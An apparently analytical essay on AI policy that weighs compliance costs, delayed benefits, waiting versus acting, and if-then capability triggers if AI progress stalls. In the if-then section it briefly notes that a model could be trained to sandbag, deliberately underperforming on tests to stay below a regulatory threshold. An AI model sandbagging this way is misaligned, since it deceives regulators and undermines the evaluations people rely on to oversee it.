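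Narayanan and Kapoor think such policies would do damage in three ways if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. One is that licences would leave fewer companies selling AI. They consider inequality and concentrated power more serious risks of an ordinary technology than catastrophe.

Regulation could also make a single failure more harmful. If it leaves many products dependent on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. A government that relied on keeping AI scarce would also be badly vulnerable if someone stole a model's weights or found a much cheaper way to train one, because it would have neglected its other defences.

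The third cost is slower diffusion. A law that treats all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk puts the same burden on software that reads scanned forms as on software that rejects applicants. Business models and job roles are still changing, and early legal categories can freeze them. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this problem because a provider can conclude that a system used only for narrow or procedural tasks is not high-risk.

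Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of scarcity. They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever happens to AI. Policies in these three groups include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems, and requiring transparency and incident reports from developers. The fourth group, which includes encouraging open-weight models and having several competing regulators, would help with ordinary AI but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

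Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty by funding better research, and to count the evidence a policy produces as one of its benefits. Researchers know very little about how criminals and hostile states use AI, and the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it reflects what journalists chose to cover.

Their argument is therefore mostly against limits on development, not regulation in general. They support transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, which are the core of California's SB 53.

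### Objections to the premise, and the replies

Critics accept much of the argument about slow effects but doubt that it makes AI safe. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI has so far affected jobs no faster than earlier technologies did, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he concludes that AI is not a normal technology. He points out that AI develops abilities its makers did not foresee, which he thinks can justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

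The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to comparing AI with electricity. A slow transformation could still be unlike any before it, because slow adoption is evidence about institutions more than about the technology. AI could also help someone make a biological weapon without acting autonomously, and a small chance of enormous harm may justify a lot of prevention.

oliviahelens also attacks a specific forecast, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events. Events have moved towards the critics here. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie with ten professional forecasters, 0.26 points per question behind. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A tie does not refute the forecast, but it leaves little room for it. Even so, oliviahelens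 grants that the conclusions about resilience and decentralisation can survive these objections.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May 2026 in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people over harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the better its justification must be. They don't reject every such measure. They consider export controls on chips modest and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

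Their main reply is that nonproliferation would be very burdensome and would delay the spread of AI by only a few months. Keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken decades of diplomacy, continual inspection and sometimes military confrontation, and it was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, they argue, and competitors match frontier models within months. A government determined to stop the spread would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps including approval of every new model and limits on where researchers may work.

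This argument understates how much frontier training still depends on scarce chips, most of them made in Taiwan. But it becomes stronger in a stall, because developers would be copying a fixed level of capability that gets cheaper to reach every year. Restrictions would have to become harsher just to keep the same models scarce.

Narayanan also defends the slow timetable in an interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. When Mounk, the interviewer, asks why the effects should take decades, Narayanan answers that AI already writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. People still have to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it, and this work has expanded to fill the time saved. Mounk replies that this may only reflect how good AI is now. If AI stalled, it would stay about that good, and his objection would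 be much weaker.

Thompson's worry would fade more slowly. There would be no new models with surprising abilities, but people could still discover what the old ones can do. The objection about biological weapons would still apply, because companies have already released models that might help a novice make them.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimates are for the EU's AI Act, and people have interpreted them very differently. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, a study for the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. Mueller's 2021 report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the Commission's evidence to reach the far more alarming total in its title, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*.

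CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, objected to this use of its work. According to its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the €31 billion seems to come from applying the 17% to all investment in AI. The Act's main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of the total and the Commission put at 5% to 15%. Counting only those systems reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion over five years, or between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion across the Commission's range. Companies also already do some of the required work, such as checking that their products are accurate, which would lower the figure further.

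The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Mueller counted the cost of setting one up. Commission staff thought counting it would be misleading because most companies making AI already had such a system, so they left it out. Mueller also argued that the dispute came down to how many AI systems would count as high-risk.

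| Cost to one company | Estimate | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance for an average AI product | about €30,000 a year | DataGuidance, from the Commission's study |
| Setting up a quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000 | CEPS |
| Maintaining that system | €71,400 a year | CEPS |

If €30,000 is 17% of the investment in an average product, that investment is about €176,000. A small company without a quality management system could therefore spend more on the system than on the product. Industry estimates are higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that puts operating costs at €300,000 a year and certification at more than €200,000. The association's members have an interest in high estimates, and the magazine's headline repeats the total that CEPS rejected four years earlier.

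In November 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act, and its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) projected savings of €297 million to €433 million. Eunews (2025) reports that simpler technical documentation for smaller companies would save at least €225 million a year. These figures cover only the costs that the Commission thought it could remove, and they apply to different measures and periods from the 2021 study. But they are of the same order of magnitude as the €600 million a year that the corrected estimate implies, and far below Mueller's €6 billion.

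Poor legislation can also make compliance more expensive. Companies told the European Commission that missing technical standards and delays in appointing national authorities threatened to raise their costs significantly. A company that doesn't know what will count as compliance has to prepare for several possibilities.

Cost figures are much scarcer for American state laws. Analysts for the California Legislature said several of SB 53's costs to the state, including enforcing its whistleblower protections, were unknown but potentially significant. Nobody seems to have published a measured cost for developers, but it is probably small relative to their size. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, spending $10 million a year on compliance would take about 2% of revenue.

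Compliance usually burdens smaller firms more. Frazier reports in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that Fortune 500 companies spent around $16 million each to comply with the EU's data protection law, while medium-sized businesses spent $3 million from much smaller budgets. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that rules concentrate an industry, though legislators can avoid this by exempting smaller companies, as California did.

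A stall would make compliance cheaper for companies that survived it. They would already have paid for their quality management systems, and a product that rarely changed would need little new paperwork. A stall caused by investors pulling out would hurt young companies more, because their income would fall while most of their compliance costs stayed the same.

### Benefits that arrive late

The benefits that regulation delays could easily be worth more than what companies spend on compliance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that the generative AI in use in August 2024 had raised US labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The same gain in the EU's economy of roughly €18 trillion would be worth between €22 billion and €158 billion a year. If regulation delayed a tenth of those gains by one year, the EU would lose between €2 billion and €16 billion. This is a crude calculation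 from old data on a different economy, but most of the range lies well above a year's compliance costs.

Some delay is worth having. Hospitals would have done better to wait before using Epic's unreliable sepsis tool.

Regulation can also speed up adoption. Americans became more willing to do business online after a law in 2000 gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones. Commercial use of small drones spread rapidly once the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor cite both cases and call the choice between regulation and diffusion "a false tradeoff". Clear liability rules for AI might similarly encourage cautious buyers such as hospitals and insurers to adopt it.

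If AI progress stalls, nearly all the remaining benefits would come from wider use of existing systems. Badly designed rules on how AI is used would then block more of those benefits than any other kind of AI rule, though rules on use would also prevent the most harm.

### American nuclear power

People who fear overregulation often cite nuclear power in the United States. On the usual account, safety rules accumulated until new plants became uneconomic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, and utilities ordered almost no reactors after 1978, though those already ordered kept opening into the 1990s. A reactor in Georgia that began commercial operation in 2023 was the first in decades to be both planned and built from scratch in the United States.

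Regulation explains only part of why American nuclear reactors became so expensive. In a 2020 paper in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation accounted for only some of that. Later plants of a given design also tended to cost more than the first, even though builders should have been learning from experience.

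Regulation still accounts for some of the soft costs, because supervisors spend part of their time on inspections and on changes that regulators demand after construction has started. Nobody can neatly separate these costs from the rest. But nuclear power had other problems at the same time. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took ten years to earn any money. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, which led to much stricter rules.

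The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weak. A utility that has to redesign a half-built reactor may have to tear out concrete, whereas a developer can change a model's safeguards after release. Nuclear rules covered every plant, but the American state laws on frontier AI exempt nearly all companies. Safety frameworks and audits cost very little compared with training runs of about $500 million.

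Licensing would make AI regulation more like nuclear regulation. If developers had to wait for approval of every model, an agency could add one requirement after another, and each delay would leave expensive chips idle. A serious accident could also quickly turn light rules into heavy ones, as it did with reactors. So even someone mainly concerned with avoiding overregulation has a reason to support modest rules that make an accident less likely.

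### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments do sometimes give up a restriction. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it, as a kind of weapon, because it feared that criminals and foreign enemies would use it to hide their messages. Companies could freely export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long, so American software makers sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. Officials also proposed "backdoors" in encryption that would always let the government read private messages. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software.

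The 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys became outdated. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Any fixed number in a law can become outdated in the same way, including the compute thresholds that now define frontier models.

Court rulings and executive decisions gradually removed the restrictions, and by 2000 companies could export strong encryption to most customers. Encryption later protected online shopping and banking. But the rules continued to cause damage after they were lifted. Many websites and browsers still contained code for the old weak keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make them use it.

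This case is encouraging because the government corrected its mistake within about a decade, but conditions were favourable. Software companies were losing foreign sales, so they had a strong reason to lobby, and programmers could argue in court that publishing code was free speech. AI developers could lobby as hard against rules that hurt them, but patients who might have had a better diagnosis without those rules would be less likely to organise.

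### How far governments can limit the damage

A limit on training more powerful systems should cost little while AI is stalled, because nobody would reach it. A fixed compute threshold, however, would cover more developers each year. Even a rule that affects nobody needs an agency to administer it, and the agency may seek new work by widening the rule's scope. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that demands for government power would keep growing unless those proposing extraordinary measures state where they would stop. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a new vote before an agency widened a rule.

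Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, protect against outdated rules. Frazier gives the example of a rule that requires American truckers to put out warning triangles when they stop by the road. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so a company might have to pay someone to ride along. Regulators have not yet approved the obvious alternative, warning lights on the truck, and some unions want to keep the old rule.

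Sunset clauses often work poorly in practice. Frazier notes that legislators may promise a later review to win over opponents and then make the law permanent without seriously reviewing it. A vague clause can also leave companies unsure whether to invest in compliance. He suggests setting clear criteria in advance and paying independent researchers to apply them. For an AI law, the criteria could include the number of incidents reported, the cost of compliance, and whether the law still covers the most capable models.

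Sunset clauses suit limits on AI development better than rules against everyday harm. A limit on training could expire during a stall without making anyone less safe until progress resumed, but if a duty to report incidents expired, the public would lose information about systems that people were using more every year.

Frazier also recommends regular reviews, though the evidence for them is mixed. Nine US federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time, though some of those changes were only clarifications. Still, some reviews were expected to save a lot of money. The health department expected to save hospitals $5 billion over five years by simplifying reporting and other duties.

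He also proposes "sunrise" clauses, which keep a law from taking effect until the regulator can enforce it. California's privacy agency fell so far behind in writing its rules that a court delayed them. The European Commission proposed something similar to a sunrise clause for AI, linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but legislators postponed the rules instead.

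Legislators can amend AI laws, as the EU did with the AI Act about eight months after the Commission proposed the changes and before most of the Act's high-risk duties had begun. The amendment was part of a wider package on digital rules that the European Commission expected to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 (*Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). But many companies wanted those changes, whereas a rule that protects an established group, like the one on warning triangles, can last long after it has stopped making sense.

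The last defence of strict rules is that a country can withstand losing some growth. The American economy kept growing for decades after utilities stopped ordering reactors, because other industries drove the growth. Losing the productivity gains estimated from AI for 2024 would have left Americans less than 1% poorer. But losing a technology's benefits can also cause deaths. Utilities burned more coal in place of the reactors they never built, and coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

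The fact that a country could survive the cost of regulation is also a much better argument for it when the alternative might be a catastrophe. If AI is about to become uncontrollable, preventing that would be well worth 1% of national income. During a long stall that danger would be remote, so a strict rule would have to be justified by the harm it prevented from existing systems.

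## Can governments wait and legislate only if progress continues?

Strict AI rules are most wasteful if progress stalls, so a government might prefer to wait and legislate only if AI keeps improving. This works only if lawmakers learn something they need to know by waiting and can then pass a law in time.

### The case for waiting

In *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay, Leicht describes how EU legislators twice designed AI rules that fitted the technology badly. They first focused on systems built for particular purposes, but general-purpose models then became the main concern. Late in the negotiations, they added duties for those models, based on training compute and checks before release. These duties also fitted badly once developers began getting much of their improvement from the computation a model uses while answering. Leicht thinks SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed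 in 2024, would have had similar trouble classifying the leading models a year later.

He doubts that lawmakers could avoid this by monitoring AI more closely. Companies can use the same chips for almost any kind of AI, so nobody could have foreseen reasoning models by counting chips. Effects on jobs and growth are easier to measure, but a sudden advance could cause harm before the statistics came out. He concludes that people do not yet know enough to write comprehensive AI regulation.

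Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the wrong rules, made too early, could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. He holds this view even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years.

Failed forecasts also damage the forecasters' credibility. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, calls this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, and advocates of restricting future AI are exposed to it because they have to describe dangers that nobody has seen. They usually hedge, but the hedges get lost in short meetings and news reports. Some officials came away thinking that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent danger than the evidence then supported, and the advocates lost standing when later studies found little current risk. Such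 rules also burden companies immediately, for example with new reporting duties, while the benefits come later and are hard to notice because they consist of disasters that did not happen.

A stall would make this problem much worse. If lawmakers passed strict limits on superhuman AI and progress then stopped, the people who had asked for those limits would struggle to get lawmakers to listen the next time.

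The pathogen example is weaker now, though, because a year after Leicht's essay, AISI reported that frontier models did help novices write feasible instructions for recovering a virus. The warnings were early, but an official who dismissed them because of who made them would have missed a real change in what the models could do.

Leicht himself supports transparency rules and better-staffed government institutions, and he opposed the moratorium on state AI laws that the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he warns against waiting for a disaster to alert people to the danger, because AI could go well until it goes very badly. He also grants that his case for better timing weakens if danger arrives in jumps.

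Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, who study technology governance, argue that governments don't have to choose between early mistakes and dangerous delay, because lawmakers can change a rule once they understand the problem better. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, they agree that lawmakers may worry about the wrong thing at first. When steam trains were new, the authorities feared that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. But Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting for certainty to letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

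They concede that legislatures struggle to agree and so tend to leave old rules alone. The record is mixed. CFG expected in *The closing window for AI governance* (2025) that the AI Act would be difficult to amend, yet the EU amended it within about a year, with many companies in favour. Lawmakers would probably find it harder to strengthen a rule that was too weak, because the people it failed to protect are less organised than the companies a stronger rule would burden.

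### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma governments face in deciding when to regulate a technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, the technology has become part of ordinary life, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved, and he wanted governments to keep their decisions easy to correct as evidence came in.

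A stall would give lawmakers time to catch up, but hospitals, schools and companies would keep building AI into their work, and those systems would become harder to remove or redesign each year.

If governments wait, the industry might also become too powerful to regulate. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers learning which rules are needed and companies gaining the strength to block them. An industry's political power depends on how many voters it employs, where they live, how much money it has and how much the public likes it. An industry can gain power quickly, as the cryptocurrency industry did when it became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections.

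A government could adopt Callander's remedies before it knows what the rules should be. It could give one agency clear authority over AI, so that companies can't choose the most lenient regulator, or it could keep the industry divided. The industry was already divided over SB 1047. According to The Signal (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it.

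The AI industry's political strength in a stall would depend on what caused the stall. If investors pulled out, AI companies would have less money for politics, though they might win sympathy by warning of job losses. If a technical limit stopped progress while customers kept paying, the companies would be rich and well established, and a government that had waited to legislate would face the strongest opposition.

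### The value of waiting, and of not waiting

Economists call the gain from delaying a decision its quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The value of the crops is known, but the value of the standing forest is uncertain because it might contain useful, undiscovered genetic material. Clearing the forest is irreversible, so an owner who waits to learn more before choosing can do better on average than one who decides today. This holds even for an owner who does not mind risk.

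Waiting has this value only if the decision is irreversible, the outcome is uncertain and delay will reduce the uncertainty. If people will know no more next year than they do now, they gain nothing by delaying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict AI rule would have an unrecoverable cost of 10 units. It would prevent 30 units of harm if AI kept improving and none if AI stalled, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Passing the rule now is worth 5, the average benefit of 15 minus the cost of 10. Waiting a year and passing it only if AI has improved is worth 10 on average, because the government gets a net benefit of 20 if AI improves and avoids the cost if it stalls.

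But this assumes that the delay does no damage. Suppose that, if AI improved, 12 of the 30 units of harm would occur during the year and could not be undone. Waiting would then be worth only 4, less than acting at once. With these odds, acting at once is better when the lasting harm from delay exceeds the cost of the rule. A strict rule that costs 10 might therefore be worth delaying, but a duty to report incidents that costs 1 is worth delaying only if the delay would do almost no lasting harm.

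Climate policy has the same two-sided problem. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming is mild, but if warming is severe, the carbon dioxide emitted while governments waited will stay in the air for centuries. In a worked example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better when they learn slowly and a tipping point may be near.

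People can learn within weeks of a new model's release whether AI progress is continuing. But some harms also happen quickly, and the release of a dangerous model's weights cannot be undone. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes the related point that when harms spread and feed on themselves, the damage from delay tends to multiply, while the burden of an early safeguard only adds up. This supports early rules on open-weight models and hacking. It is a much weaker argument for early rules on a biased recruitment tool, which harms one applicant at a time and which its owner can switch off.

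### A formal model of when to hold back

Few economists have modelled these questions for AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and it would do more damage if it had become more powerful. A sector that had already adopted it might then be unable to switch back.

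Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each quiet year makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, and λ is the rate at which a disaster would reveal itself if it is, then μ changes over time as follows:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

For example, if people initially think a technology has a 50% chance of being harmful, and a harmful technology would take five years on average to cause visible harm (λ = 0.2), then five years without visible harm lower that probability to about 27%.

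A sector should adopt the new technology once this condition holds:

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (lifetime loss from being stuck with a harmful technology)

Here η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first. Adoption should start slowly and speed up only when people are fairly sure the technology is safe. Companies would adopt too early if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that a government might ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

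Their most surprising result is that the faster the technology improves, the more slowly society should adopt it, at least when a disaster would do great damage. Rapid improvement means more would be lost in a disaster. It also makes a short delay matter less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

By the same reasoning, a stall would usually justify faster adoption and lighter rules. This fits the idea behind waiting, that rules should tighten only if AI keeps improving. But the regulator in this model can tighten a rule as soon as the evidence changes, without drafting a bill, finding a majority or hiring inspectors. The model is therefore a guide to how strict rules should be at each point, but not to when a legislature should start work on them.

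Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion depends just as much on their assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that people learn from use, and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because faster adoption reveals harms sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can undo it. A summary by Economic Policy gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

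Testing before release can reveal some harms but not others. AISI can measure how well a model hacks before anyone sells it, so there is little reason to wait for evidence from customers' use. But no laboratory test could show how ten years of friendship with a chatbot affects a teenager.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They assume that a company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, and that nobody can scale the technology back down. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. If the company goes more slowly than the cap allows, the public loses nothing on average, because the company probably has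 good reasons for holding back. The cap would have no effect in a stall, but while AI improved a regulator would have to set and keep revising it, which few governments could do today.

### How long two laws took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Accountability in AI* (2021) estimates that AI regulation went from general debate about principles to an EU proposal about twice as fast as data protection had.

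The proposal covered only systems with a specific purpose and did not define general-purpose AI, as the lawyer Tekla Emborg points out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023). The Commission also received little technical advice during its consultation that summer. According to *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), businesses and their associations sent 52% of the 303 responses, while academic and research institutions sent 6%.

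Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and a year after that for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. But the technical standards were late, so the EU postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

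California moved much faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have imposed safety requirements on models that cost more than $100 million to build, including a way to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying it would stifle innovation. Leicht's *Powerless Predictions* partly attributes the veto to the imprecision of compute thresholds. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that focused on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

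| Rules | First proposed | Duties begin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier rules (SB 1047, then SB 53) | February 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 11 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, in a proposal that left them out | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

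California's case offers some support for waiting. In the year after the veto, lawmakers wrote a law that the governor would sign and some of the industry could accept. But the extra year did not help them find the right target. They kept a compute threshold, which many of Anthropic's models now fall below.

AI changed far more than the bills did in that time. On METR's measure, the length of software tasks AI can complete grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Task length therefore doubled about seven times between California's first bill and a law taking effect. If the pace held, it would double another five times during the sixteen months by which the EU postponed its first high-risk duties. These figures are rough and cover only software, but the EU's timetable would still look slow unless the estimated pace were several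 times too high.

The spread of open-weight models is a more practical measure of how long governments can wait. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If a government started work on a law when a closed model first showed a dangerous skill, an open model with the same skill could be free to download long before the law took effect, even if the government moved as fast as California.

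Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, a large expansion of surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Governments that wait could reasonably expect to act as quickly after an AI disaster, but a law written in weeks mostly contains ideas officials already had. Officials had been asking for some of the Patriot Act's powers for years before the attacks. Leicht similarly thinks that chances to pass AI laws come suddenly and pass quickly, so only people who have prepared can use them. Waiting to legislate is therefore much safer for a government that has already drafted its rules and hired its experts.

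A government that waits also has to decide what would lead it to legislate. If a government had promised in March 2024 to regulate only if AI kept improving, that condition would have been met many times over by now. Without a stated condition, a government can always find a reason to wait longer, such as a disappointing release that critics take for the start of a stall.

### Preparing now and restricting later

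In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI recommend that governments avoid strict rules for now but quickly build the ability to regulate, mainly because institutions take a long time to build. Governments would collect reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, and write legal definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. Winter and Bullock think the costs would fall mostly on taxpayers and that the burden on companies would be negligible.

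The last point is too optimistic about mandatory testing before release, since every week of testing delays a model that cost a great deal to train. The other items on the list are cheap, and most would be useful if progress stalled. Staff take the longest to acquire, and they also keep a regulator independent. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warns that rules made too early may become rigid, and that a regulator without its own expertise is more likely to serve the companies it oversees.

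Emborg describes another way to save time, which is for a legislature to let an agency update parts of a law. The EU does this with "delegated acts", which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In 2023 the Parliament wanted to let the Commission add new areas to the high-risk list, while the Commission had asked only for the power to change the uses within existing areas. The wider power would make the law quicker to update, but elected politicians would no longer have to approve each change.

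### If-then rules

Lawmakers can also pass an if-then rule now, with duties that begin only when a model shows a named capability. For instance, if a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network without help, its developer must protect the weights against theft by a hostile state. Several AI companies already make promises of this kind in their safety frameworks. As a law, the rule would cost almost nothing if AI never reached the named capability. If AI did reach it, the legislature would already have a law in place.

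A law that takes effect only if progress continues needs an agreed test of progress, which is hard to write. Test results depend on how much computation the tester allows. Allowing more raised GPT-5.3 Codex's result on hacking tasks from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, so a law with a 5-hour trigger would have covered the model only under the more generous procedure. Measurement error can be just as large. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that a company and a regulator could cite the same study in court for opposing claims.

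Leicht thinks any trigger will be either too vague or too easy to game. If the law leaves the decision to a panel of experts, companies can't predict when their duties will begin. If it names an exact test, developers can train a model to do well on it, or to "sandbag", meaning perform worse than it could to stay below the threshold. He also thinks politicians get little credit for a law that has no effect when it passes and may never have one.

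The second objection looks weaker when people doubt that progress will last. A legislator who expects a stall and one who expects rapid progress can both vote for a rule that takes effect only if progress continues. Still, each may suspect the other of planning to rewrite it later.

The regulator also needs access to the stronger models that companies have not yet released. Developers can use these models for their own research, and thieves can steal them, months before the public sees them. A trigger that applied only at release would come too late to address either danger.

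Testers who find a dangerous ability also need the power to bring the legal duties into force, the staff to check compliance and enough independence to resist pressure from companies. Leicht, in *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, worries that people get used to inaction when alarming test results have no consequences. An if-then rule avoids this only if the duties take effect automatically.

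Some duties also take time to meet. Suppose a developer needs nine months to secure its model weights against a foreign intelligence service, while the length of task AI can complete doubles every three months. That length would grow eightfold before the protection was ready. Lawmakers would therefore have to set the trigger at an eighth of the length they feared, and most politicians would struggle to tell a rule that started so early from an ordinary one.

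### The missed trigger

The trigger in an if-then rule can go off too soon or not at all. A false alarm costs the developer money, but the regulator can lift the duty after a better test. If the trigger is missed, the duty never starts and nobody knows that it should have. This is the main weakness of if-then rules, because people may feel protected by a law whose duties have never taken effect.

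Tests can miss a dangerous ability in several ways. A developer may test with too little computation or poor tools, and outsiders may get much more out of the model after release by building better scaffolding around it. A model may also be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test. It may pass the warning level and the danger level in a single jump, since hacking ability has already risen in sudden leaps. A duty to protect the model's weights is useless if they are already public when someone finds the mistake.

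Regulators are less likely to miss a dangerous ability if they use several different tests, repeat them after release and allow as much computation as a well-funded attacker could afford. They could also apply the duties to every frontier model unless its developer shows that the ability is absent. That would catch more dangerous models, but it would give up much of the saving that makes if-then rules attractive, because companies would have to provide this proof even if progress stalled.

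If AI stalled at its present level, some if-then rules would still take effect. The best closed models already have some of the abilities that lawmakers might name as triggers, so the duties would apply to their developers at once and to smaller companies as they caught up. For these abilities, a government has nothing left to wait for and might as well pass an ordinary rule.

Incident reports are the best protection against a trigger that fails to go off, because they don't depend on anyone having predicted the danger. If criminals start using a model in a way that its tests did not reveal, the first sign will probably be a break-in to the computer systems of a hospital or a company. A regulator that already receives incident reports can start the duties without the trigger, whereas one that planned to set up reporting only after the trigger went off would still be waiting for it.

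## What happens when a stall ends, and does it matter if policy caused it?

AI recovered from both of its winters. In his 2024 essay on plateaus, Leicht argued that the recovery is the dangerous part, because a lull weakens AI safety politically while the risks of the next advance build up unnoticed.

### Leicht's argument

During a lull, AI companies release few striking models and few new kinds of harm make the news, so legislators relax. Companies press legislators to remove safeguards, hoping to revive growth. Some officials decide that the earlier warnings were false and stop trusting the people who gave them, even on new proposals.

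During a stall, two kinds of overhang build up. An overhang is a stock of resources or adoption that makes later progress, or its effects, more sudden. A compute overhang forms because chips get cheaper, energy supply grows and more people train as engineers, whether or not AI improves. When someone finds a better method, or investors return, developers can use all of these resources at once. Leicht imagines language models arriving when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient. They would have improved much faster, and lawmakers would have had much less time to respond.

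An adoption overhang forms during a stall because people keep building AI into their work. Early chatbots had many faults but did little damage, since hardly anyone depended on them and users had not given them much valuable data. The next generation would arrive when people already trusted AI with their records, payments and customer service, so its early faults would do more harm, and developers would have no experimental period to fix them.

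The new systems might also fail in new ways. Deep learning made automated decisions much harder to explain than they were with simple algorithms, but it doesn't seem to produce the single-minded pursuit of a fixed goal that worried some early writers on AI risk. Safety methods designed for one kind of AI may not work on its successor, and people would have to find this out while the successor was spreading quickly.

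Leicht therefore wants advocates to admit that AI progress could plateau, and wants governments to invest in expertise, access and tools that would help with any kind of AI.

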